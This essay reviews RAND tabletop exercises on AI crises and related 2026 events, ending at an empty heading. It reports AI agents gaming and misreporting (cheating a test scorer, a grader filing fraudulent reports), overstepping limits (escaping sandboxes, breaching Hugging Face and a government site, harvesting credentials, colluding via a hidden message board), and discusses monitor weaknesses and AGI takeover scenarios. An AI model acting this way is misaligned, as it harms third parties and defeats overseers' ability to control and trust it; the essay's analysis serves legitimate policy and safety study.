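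RAND published its report on Cyber Surprise in March 2026. In this exercise China has the lead, so US officials worry about AI hacking tools they can't inspect or switch off. This resembles the situation Mitre described in the Senate testimony, except that the United States is the country at risk of a crippling first strike.

The following month, the American company Anthropic announced a leap in the hacking ability of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because of that ability, it limited access to selected organizations, which could use the model to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing.

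Defenders can therefore gain a great deal if a cautious developer reaches a capability first. Suppose a new model reveals 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws each month. After five months, only about 30 are left. If they fix a tenth each month, about 590 are left, and an attacker with a similar model is still very dangerous. If China gets the model first and keeps it secret, American defenders don't get this head start.

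The five months in this example are realistic, since the Chinese developer Zhipu took about that long to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. The benefit to defenders depended on how many flaws they had fixed by then.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the size of the leap in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear.

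Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A model might notice that a program mishandles very long passwords, for example, but be unable to use that mistake to take over the computer. Defenders benefit most from a model that finds flaws, because they can often fix one without knowing how to exploit it. Attackers need a working exploit. Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, which attackers need more, though defenders can also use this skill to work out which flaws are urgent.

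A jump of seven months is large for a government. At the earlier rate of progress, officials would have expected this ability around November 2026 and might have planned for that date. But the ability itself was foreseeable, so a government following the trend could already have started to prepare.

Mythos Preview makes one part of Cyber Surprise more plausible, since it showed that hacking ability can improve sharply from one model to the next. It doesn't show that China is likely to make such an advance first, and the public evidence from 2026 points to an American lead of several months. But this evidence could miss a better Chinese model, since a military laboratory would probably keep its abilities secret rather than announce them as Anthropic did.

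Defense One (2026) reported in July that Representative Michael McCaul told participants in a congressional war game on China that their committee had heard about "the amount of destruction that Mythos can do" in the wrong hands. The attacks in the game involved stolen credentials, interference with logistics systems, and a prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions.

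Actors other than China could also misuse AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI available by April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people who used AI did not perform significantly better at hacking tasks, and almost never completed the harder ones.

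But better hacking doesn't automatically give a country a decisive military advantage. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Sulmeyer identifies three characteristics that have mostly confined them to tactical uses and expects AI to affect all three, though not equally. Officials who face a scenario like Cyber Surprise should therefore ask both how good China's model is and what China could achieve with its lead. A model that can break into a power company might still be unable to cut a city's power for long if engineers can switch to manual controls.

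### European officials and a dangerous national champion

RAND Europe has used the same method for a cyber crisis in which the attackers are criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 participants played members of a national Cabinet.

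In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. Pressuring the first developer then does little, because criminals can switch to the other model.

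The officials debated whether they were facing a national crisis or an ordinary law enforcement problem, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries.

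Like the participants in Two Moonshots, they had no independent way to check what the developer told them. They thought public funding and government purchasing could give the state leverage to demand more information. The idea is also useful for Washington, since the company in Two Moonshots is asking for government support, which officials could make conditional on access to its model.

The European scenario resembles the events of 2026 more closely than Cyber Surprise does. A developer in a democratic country had a model with dangerous hacking skills, and a few months later an open-weight model made comparable skills available to everyone. Shamir and colleagues published their report in July, two months before the American assessment of Zhipu's model. Open-weight models had been following the leading closed ones for years, so the resemblance isn't strong evidence that RAND can predict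 crises. But it suggests that an exercise based on an existing trend may be more useful to officials than one that depends on a surprise.

### What the exercises can and can't show

Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises are well suited to finding questions officials can't answer and tools they don't have. If groups of experienced people repeatedly ask whether a claim about AGI is true, and nobody knows who in the government could check, that is worth knowing even if the scenario is unlikely. The government can then investigate the gap directly, without relying on the exercise.

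The results don't show how likely a crisis is, because RAND chooses the crisis. Running Two Moonshots 100 times wouldn't measure the probability of a Chinese crash program. RAND has used other methods to estimate likelihood. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) collected 327 forecasts from 67 people on the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. RAND has since closed the initiative, which is a pity, because forecasts of this kind could help it decide which crises to rehearse.

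The exercises also don't show which response would work. RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so the group's decisions in the first turn don't affect the second. In Two Moonshots, whether participants recommend an agreement with China or a race against it, they next learn that an American company says it has AGI. They can criticize their earlier advice, but they don't see its consequences.

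In the usual format, nobody plays China. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which a bipartisan group played Washington and a custom AI agent played Beijing. The developers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An opponent that responds can show players that a move meant to deter China might provoke it. But the operations this agent learned from had all been discovered, and China's best ones may still be secret.

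RAND acknowledges several of these limits. Smith and colleagues call their findings "an initial view" and say that their list of capabilities includes only those that participants raised. They also say that RAND will need enough runs of each scenario before it can judge which policies are best. More runs would help RAND learn what people tend to recommend, but they wouldn't be enough to show that the recommendations are good, because 50 groups can share the same mistaken belief about China.

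RAND's choice of participants may reinforce shared beliefs. For the exercise on rogue AI agents, it invited some policymakers because they had shown an interest in AI, and others because its own experts or people it had already invited recommended them. These policymakers probably have more useful things to say than randomly chosen officials would, but they may also be more willing than most to accept that AGI could arrive within 18 months.

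An exercise's findings can also include ideas that its designers introduced. In the 1995 exercises, RAND introduced a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems and procedures that would keep the country running through a cyberattack. Participants found the idea very attractive, although they weren't sure how to achieve it. Their approval was useful feedback, but weaker evidence of a need than if they had come up with the idea themselves. Participants in the AGI exercises likewise discuss options that RAND has drafted on behalf of their fictional staffs.

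*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism. It argues that stories about cyber catastrophe have circulated in Washington for 30 years, and that they treat disaster as inevitable and are told to frighten people into policies that benefit the storyteller. The essay is mainly about AI companies, which *Axios* reported in October 2026 were rehearsing for a major AI-enabled attack and "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson traces their exercises back to RAND's. The essay also points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, as in RAND's 1990s scenario, but that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

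The point about Iran is a good warning against treating a detailed scenario as a forecast. The exercises may still have been useful, since better defenses could be one reason the attacks did little damage. The charge of self-interest applies less to RAND than to companies that sell AI, though RAND has something to gain if governments take AGI seriously. Several funders of its exercises, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, also fund efforts to reduce risks from AI. Lawson agrees that planning for an uncertain future is important and notes that political scientists have been working to make wargaming more systematic.

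Some of RAND's plans would help with that. Smith and colleagues want to see whether future participants do better with capabilities that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to trace an attack. They may also ask participants to find faults in playbooks RAND has already written. Both ideas would work better with a comparison group. For example, RAND could run Two Moonshots 20 times and give ten randomly chosen groups an independent assessment of the company's claim. If those groups were no more likely than the others to agree on their advice, the disagreement would probably be about values or China, and a better testing team wouldn't resolve it.

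## Crisis exercises on a pandemic and on social disruption

RAND's Viral Uplift exercise begins when an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a global pandemic. Several governments and nonstate groups then race to get similar biological weapons. "Uplift" is researchers' term for how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. As in the exercises on China, participants acted as a simulated National Security Council.

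The pandemic in this scenario also shows doubters that AI can produce such a weapon, and officials have to decide how much to tell the world about the virus. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine developers started work within days. Publishing the sequence of an AI-generated virus would also speed up vaccine development, but it could help people who want to copy the virus.

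### What participants disagreed about

Participants disagreed about whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats or a game changer. If it is only a force multiplier, it makes people who could already build a weapon faster or more effective, and governments can keep watching the same weapons programs and terrorist groups, but more closely. If it is a game changer, it allows new people to build such weapons or makes new kinds of weapon possible, and governments that watch only the same programs and groups will miss much of the danger.

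Some later evidence favors the second view. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly better with AI in controlled trials. Separate design tools can produce molecules that never existed in nature. But no ethical trial can let people finish a weapon, so the results don't show how many would have succeeded. RAND's scenario also assumes part of the answer, because in it an AI-generated virus has already caused a pandemic.

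Participants also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restrictions work even against attackers nobody has identified, but they fail once a capable model is available to download. Targeting particular groups leaves legitimate users alone, but it requires good intelligence, and a handful of people in a rented laboratory are hard to find.

RAND has since worked on another option, controlling access to data. Biological AI models learn from large datasets, only some of which would be much use for building a weapon. RAND's Guerra said the aim was for only legitimate scientists to have access to the most dangerous datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Most biological data could then stay open. However, the measure can't do much about data that is already public or models already trained on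 it.

Participants also disagreed about escalation and deterrence, including what another country would have to do before the United States retaliated. Threats of punishment work on people who are deciding whether to attack, so they can't deter accidents in the same way. They might still make governments run their laboratories more carefully, but they might also lead a government that has had a leak to hide it for as long as possible, leaving everyone else less time to respond.

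Washington would have to choose when to act against the countries racing to acquire the weapon. It could act when they start research, when they have something usable, or only after they use it. Acting early gives the best chance of stopping them but relies on the weakest evidence, since a weapons program and a vaccine program can look alike from outside. Existing treaties offer little help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that also works on biological dangers, argues in NTI (2025) that institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention lack the capabilities and agility to deal with AI. The convention has no inspectors, for instance.

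Security was also in tension with scientific and commercial progress, a problem AI companies already face. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reports that the company doesn't offer protein design and some other biological research abilities for general use in its most capable model. This presumably makes misuse harder, but it also keeps a useful tool from university laboratories without special access.

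### Why early warning came first

Participants called better biological surveillance and early warning the most important capability for the government to develop. This was an easy point to agree on, because a network that tests hospital patients or wastewater for unfamiliar viruses is useful whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, and it also helps with natural outbreaks. If infections double every four days, an alarm raised 16 days sooner comes when one sixteenth as many people are infected.

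Such an alarm shows that a virus is spreading, but usually not who made it or who else is trying to make one. So participants also wanted the government to monitor the spread of these weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Counterintelligence would help stop spies from stealing dangerous research or models from American laboratories.

Shenk and colleagues turned these requests into playbooks. To take an invented example, a playbook for early warning might specify who must be told within an hour when three airports detect the same unknown virus, and who can then order travelers to take tests. Without it, officials might spend the days gained by early detection arguing about who was in charge.

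ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, says participants thought that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. They preferred to build resilience through more vaccines and treatments, partnerships with private companies, and better detection of threats. The rapid spread of open-weight models in 2026 supports their pessimism about containment, but restrictions that eventually fail can still be worthwhile. Delaying a dangerous capability by a year would give companies another year to develop vaccines. The summary also notes that the exercises pointed to a need for both restrictions on AI and action against malicious actors.

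The ten runs give this advice more support than the six runs of Two Moonshots could, but the total of 119 participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People in a group of 12 influence one another, and one persuasive virologist could change everyone's priorities. The number of independent opinions RAND collected is therefore closer to ten than to 119.

### When whole occupations disappear

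RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario concerns disruption to the economy and society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines it with a related scenario, Economic Crisis. The participants in these 26 games came from government, business and civil society (organizations such as unions, charities and professional bodies).

The participants in Viral Uplift advised a president, who can close borders, spend federal money and threaten other countries. Company directors and union leaders don't have those powers, but they can decide whether to dismiss staff, which AI systems to buy or oppose, and what to tell their employees or members. They also have to live with the consequences of government decisions.

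Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets to cope. American unemployment insurance, for example, pays most people for up to 26 weeks while they look for similar work, and employers fund it through a payroll tax. If the share of the workforce claiming benefits rose from 3% to 12%, the cost would quadruple while the number of people on payrolls fell by about 9%. Workers would also be unable to find another job in an occupation that AGI had taken over, even with 26 weeks to search.

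Sytsma concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has. The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that governments can sometimes create new tools quickly. US unemployment rose to almost 15% in the spring of 2020, and within weeks Congress had added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, although outdated state computer systems delayed many payments. But Congress expected that crisis to pass. Workers whose occupations had permanently disappeared might need support for many years, and voters would have to keep agreeing to pay for it.

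The players know a good deal about how employers and benefit systems behave under pressure, so their view that the safety net would fail deserves attention. Their view of how quickly AGI would replace workers is much less informative, because the pace was largely built into the scenario.

### Why legitimacy matters

According to Sytsma, the players were preparing for a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". An institution has social legitimacy if people accept its right to make decisions, including decisions that hurt them. A worker who loses a job to a competitor may be angry but still think the rules are fair, especially if other jobs are available. The same worker may think the rules are unfair if AGI has eliminated the whole occupation, the profits go to a few companies, and nobody asked the public whether it wanted this.

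RAND's report lists the concentration of power, economic disruption and lost jobs among the dangers of AGI. The five national security problems that Mitre and Predd listed in 2025 largely omitted these dangers, and the games help explain why they belong in security planning. In a war or a pandemic, a government relies on people to follow instructions, pay taxes and believe what officials tell them. If many citizens think the government has sided with the companies that replaced them, fewer of them may take a new vaccine. Sending in more police could make the distrust worse.

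Business and civil society may be able to help where governments can't. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, draw on five RAND exercises as well as interviews and earlier research. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private companies do most of the leading research and technology is moving faster than regulation. They suggest steps that organizations could take under existing laws and market conditions:

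- Leading AI developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk tasks could set up separate risk teams and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Smaller companies could start by listing their uses of AI, making one executive responsible, and ensuring that people can override the AI in important decisions.
- Large customers, investors and insurers could favor developers with good safety practices. A hospital chain, for example, could refuse to buy from a company that won't share its test results.
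- Employers, unions, charities and community groups could retrain workers, help their communities withstand shocks, and give people credible information about AI.

Market pressure should work best on common, visible failures. An insurer can price the risk that a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, because the insurer will soon have thousands of claims to learn from. It has no claims history for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the damage might bankrupt both the insurer and the developer anyway.

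Charities can't replace much lost income either. American foundations together give away a little over $100 billion a year, while American wages and salaries come to more than $12 trillion. Losing 5% of those wages would cost workers over $600 billion. Retraining only helps if there are enough jobs to retrain for. Civil society can probably contribute more through the trust people have in its members, since a nurse or a union representative may persuade people who would ignore a federal official.

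### How the choice of participants shapes the findings

The officials in Viral Uplift wanted surveillance and intelligence, while Cibralic and colleagues emphasize company practices, retraining and public trust. RAND gave the groups different crises, so this difference may not be due only to who took part. Almost anyone would ask about disease surveillance in a pandemic and about unemployment benefits during mass layoffs.

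NTI's exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference is a closer comparison because it also involved an AI-enabled pandemic. Its participants were senior international leaders from government, industry, academia and think tanks. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* concludes that existing security regimes aren't equipped for AI-enabled biological threats, but that someone could intervene at several points to prevent misuse. RAND's participants, who were advising one government, focused more on what that government should be able to do.

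An international group naturally thinks more about shared rules. But the scenarios also differed. In NTI's, someone exploits AI to cause harm, while in RAND's the outbreak is an accident. The two organizations also wrote up the results, and NTI has long campaigned for stronger international safeguards.

AI companies have asked different questions in their own exercises. In *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) reports that leading AI companies are running Pentagon-style war games, and interprets these as preparation for a massive political revolt against their products. After the same disaster, a health official would want to know how to protect the public, a company might want to know how to survive the public's anger, and a union might see that anger as its best chance to get a new law passed.

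RAND could test how much these differences come from people's backgrounds and how much from the roles they play. It could run Viral Uplift with security officials and union leaders, assigning them at random to the National Security Council or the board of a large hospital network. If union leaders on the council asked for more counterintelligence, the request would come from their role. If they asked for sick pay so that infected people could afford to stay home, their background would matter more.

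Sick pay could slow a pandemic considerably, but a group of intelligence experts might never mention it, and a government that used only their list of priorities could easily miss it. RAND can reduce this problem by inviting more varied groups, though a two-hour discussion among 12 people can include only a limited range of expertise.

### Demands that recur

Girven wrote in October 2025 that RAND would eventually combine insights from its different scenarios into practical recommendations. Sytsma's report of November 2026 partly does this. It draws on far more games than the earlier reports, but both its scenarios are about economic and social disruption. It therefore can't show whether the same demands would come up after a cyberattack or a pandemic, though comparing it with the other reports gives some idea.

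Participants in very different exercises wanted decisions agreed in advance. European officials asked for thresholds for deciding when criminal hacking had become a national crisis, and RAND's reports on Viral Uplift and economic disruption propose playbooks. The playbooks are weaker evidence of this than the officials' request, because RAND's analysts look for possible playbooks after every exercise and would probably find some regardless of what participants said. Agreeing on decisions in advance still seems sensible for a pandemic and for mass unemployment, since both can get much worse while officials argue.

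The groups also shared a need for trustworthy information, though for different reasons. Officials in the exercises on China and in Europe had no independent way to check what AI companies told them. Cibralic and colleagues worry more about whether the public will believe what it hears about AI. Viral Uplift involves both problems, since a warning system has to detect the virus correctly and people then have to act on the warning.

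The demand for closer work with private companies probably depends least on who takes part. Participants in Two Moonshots wanted a framework for dealing with AI developers, those in Viral Uplift wanted partnerships with industry, and Cibralic and colleagues start from the fact that private companies control most frontier AI, which anyone can check without running an exercise. Different groups would probably disagree about the terms, however. A security official may want early access to a company's models, while a union may want a say in how employers use them.

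## Loss of control in the scenarios

In most of RAND's futures and exercises, people hold the power and use AI well or badly, but RAND has also explored what might happen if they lost control of AI. The AGI Coup, one of the eight futures, describes a lasting AI takeover. RAND separately studied whether AI could kill everyone, and in the Robot Insurgency exercise, officials face a crisis caused by rogue AI agents.

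### How the AGI Coup happens

In the AGI Coup, a few well-funded companies race to build AGI. They use their systems to design chips, write software and do AI research, which speeds up progress until the systems are clearly superhuman. Armed forces rely on AGI for more and more critical tasks, and anyone who is more cautious falls behind. The companies move too fast to build good safeguards, and the AGIs start cooperating to pursue their own goals. Some people notice, but by then society depends on the AGIs so heavily that nobody can turn them off.

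In this scenario, humanity survives, but a coalition of AGIs becomes the most powerful actor in world politics and shapes global policy for its own benefit.

Pavel and colleagues base the story on four assumptions:

- Capable AI systems come to pursue goals that conflict with humanity's interests.
- Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them.
- The systems collude effectively.
- Together, they can displace governments.

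The coup requires all four assumptions to hold. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of a coup would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. Moderate disagreements about each assumption can therefore lead to a large disagreement about how likely the coup is.

When RAND published the report in July 2025, the evidence came mostly from theory and small experiments. A year later, an incident at OpenAI provided much better evidence on the first three assumptions.

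### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They turned a shared software service into a message board, and some began attacking outside companies to find answers to the test.

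In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the board between 7 and 13 July. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI says this effort was wasted because the agents had read online that the scorer would check how they got their answers, but OpenAI's own version didn't.

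The public account of the breach is detailed but incomplete, and most of it comes from OpenAI. The company let in three outside researchers for six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They say that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach.

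### Goals of their own

To support the first assumption, Pavel and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems learned unintended goals, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power. The Hugging Face incident is a much larger example of unintended goals. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced the cheating. The agents kept pursuing a high score in ways their developers didn't want.

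Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access that might help the group. This is a modest form of the power-seeking that theorists predicted, since access to more computers is useful for almost any goal.

But the agents were trying to pass a test. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had plans for after the test, and a coup would require goals that last for months or years. The incident supports the claim that capable systems can pick up unintended goals, but it does not show whether those goals would ever be ambitious enough to threaten governments.

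### When oversight fails

Pavel and colleagues give two main reasons oversight might fail. One is automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's judgment, especially when they have to decide quickly or can't easily check it. The other is that AI companies plan to use AI to supervise more advanced AI, so errors could compound.

OpenAI already relies on AI supervisors, and they have made serious mistakes. In one case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. In October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

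People made mistakes too. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what the agents were doing. The company fixed the service, incidentally erasing the board, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had built a new board.

OpenAI hadn't switched on much of its oversight, so this doesn't show that oversight can't work. The company has a system that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work, and says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on this test.

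Those results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, an advantage the monitor wouldn't have against a new kind of misbehavior. The monitor also depends on models writing down what they are doing. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about misbehavior than before.

Pavel and colleagues also point out that many industries added safeguards, such as seatbelts and nuclear reactor protections, only after serious accidents. OpenAI did the same after the incident, blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extending its monitoring. Learning from accidents works as long as the first really bad one is survivable. One of the outside investigators, writing in *Planned Obsolescence*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and warned that it might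 be the last.

### Collusion

The evidence for collusion has changed the most. In 2025, Pavel and colleagues cited early work suggesting that language models might collude, but acknowledged that their scenario assumed far more collusion than anyone had shown. The agents at OpenAI then divided up the work without anyone telling them to. Some looked for security holes, others searched for passwords, and others coordinated. OpenAI thinks the behavior came from training other agents to work in teams and spread to agents meant to work alone.

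The agents conspired poorly. They blocked each other's work and ignored requests to stop. Some read the board, decided that the group was acting unethically and left. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Agents like these would struggle to sustain a conspiracy against a government, although it was a security monitor that eventually alerted OpenAI's staff.

All the agents also came from one company. In the AGI Coup, several companies build AGIs, and these might have conflicting goals and little reason to trust each other. But the agents at OpenAI trusted strangers too easily. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. Such trust makes collusion between different companies' systems easier to imagine, but it suggests that defenders might be able to disrupt a group of agents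 by posting false messages.

### Displacing governments

There is no comparable evidence for the fourth assumption. Pavel and colleagues say it is hard to assess because it depends on what the AGIs can do, which safeguards protect sensitive operations, and how well governments can defend key resources. They suggest that a takeover by military AIs might resemble an ordinary military coup, but they don't try to explain how it would happen.

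The agents at OpenAI were a long way from this. When the company noticed them, it began stopping the tests they were running in. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an incident summary from late July, says that no agents left OpenAI's network, although they had broken into other companies' systems. Even if they had escaped and avoided removal, they would have needed a way to make governments obey.

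In the AGI Coup, people do much of this work for the AGIs by giving them critical jobs in the armed forces and the economy. The fourth assumption therefore depends at least as much on the authority people have already given AGIs as on the AGIs' skill at hacking.

### Handing over authority

Pavel and colleagues briefly describe another route, in which people voluntarily let AGI run more of society because it is more efficient. Misaligned AGIs could then use the authority they had been given, without having to collude or seize anything. RAND calls this "highly speculative", but the early steps seem more plausible than a coup, because each could be a sensible decision.

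Suppose a tax office lets an AGI draft its rulings, and staff check every one. After a year they have corrected one in a thousand, so the office checks only a sample and doesn't replace people who retire. Ten years later, few staff remember how to do the work. If the AGI then starts favoring certain taxpayers, the office may not notice, and switching the AGI off would stop tax collection.

Some organizations, including OpenAI, already have little choice but to use AI for most of their checks on AI agents. OpenAI found one of its incidents through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A person who spent a minute on each run would need more than 8,000 working years to review a billion.

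Other RAND work treats this kind of delegation as a normal part of adopting AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) notes the enthusiasm for agents that might augment or even replace human actors. By contrast, an expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks people could lose power quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually, and that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not.

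People who delegate authority to an AGI keep control as long as they can take that authority back. The tax office could keep enough trained staff to run without the AGI and practice doing so once a year. But that costs money, and an office under pressure to save might cut it first. RAND's crisis exercises are poorly suited to studying loss of control through delegation, because there may never be a single event that brings the president's advisers together.

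### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try. The collapse of civilization didn't count as extinction, because even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

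They examined three pathways:

| Pathway | What it would require | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Control over the arsenals of nine countries | A catastrophe, but some people would probably survive |
| Pathogens | Several extremely lethal pathogens, rapid global spread, and a way to reach people who isolate themselves | A plausible extinction threat, but very hard to carry out |
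| Climate change | Secret production of a few hundred million tons of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | Possible with such gases, but not by speeding up ordinary climate change |

The team set such a strict standard because a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and there aren't enough nuclear weapons to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating without people to maintain it. The team thinks an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

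Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, and could force some people to kill others, or wait and try something else. This is a good answer to the argument from survivors, because a remote community that escapes a pandemic isn't safe if a hostile AI still runs the world a century later. But the objection assumes that the AI has already taken control and will keep it, which is the hardest part. The two sides seem to disagree more about how likely a takeover is than about what could follow one.

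The AGI Coup scenario requires less than extinction does, because its AGIs don't need to aim to kill people and can rely on them to keep power plants running. The study is therefore only mildly reassuring, since people could permanently lose control of AI even if the conditions for extinction aren't met.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger, because people greatly value the technology's benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

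### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

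A week later, in the second turn, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

Smith and colleagues list 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run had 11 officials and no analysts, while the third had one official and 11 analysts. Comparing the two could have been useful, but RAND reports most findings for all four runs together. When it says that participants in "all exercises" wanted something, the agreement between such different groups is reassuring, but it is still mostly the opinion of people who study these problems professionally.

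The discussions turned on seven issues:

- who was responsible, and whether China was involved
- whether more attacks were coming
- whether the government could shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them
- which infrastructure to disconnect first
- what the emergency measures would do to the economy and society
- how the public would react
- what a rogue AI agent might want, and how to communicate with it

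### Why it mattered who did it

Participants thought the best responses to different attackers were mutually exclusive. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States and China would need to cooperate even more closely to lock down their networks quickly and stop it from spreading.

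The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for help with Chinese computer networks. Chinese leaders might also suspect that the rogue agent story was an excuse to access those networks.

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. If the agents double the number of computers they control every 12 hours, that number could grow about 16,000-fold in the week it takes to identify them, unless they run out of vulnerable machines. If the attacker is instead a state with a fixed set of targets, a week's delay may do much less harm. The government would have to decide how long to wait without knowing which situation it was in.

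The possible culprits also overlap. A Chinese company might lose control of an agent by accident, or a terrorist group might release one that it can't stop. In either case, the agent's builder would not be the one directing it now. Participants seem to have recognized this, because they asked for ways to identify an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. An accident at a Chinese company would make cooperation more urgent, since its engineers would probably know the agent best.

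Participants also looked for no-regret options, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They identified three:

- strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems
- isolate data centers that the attacker may have compromised
- plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

These options don't depend on who the attacker is, but the government could still regret some of them. Isolating a data center could cut a hospital off from records it stores there, and that harm would be needless if the attacker never reached the data center. Improving defenses and plans is safer because the government can do it before a crisis.

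### What participants asked for

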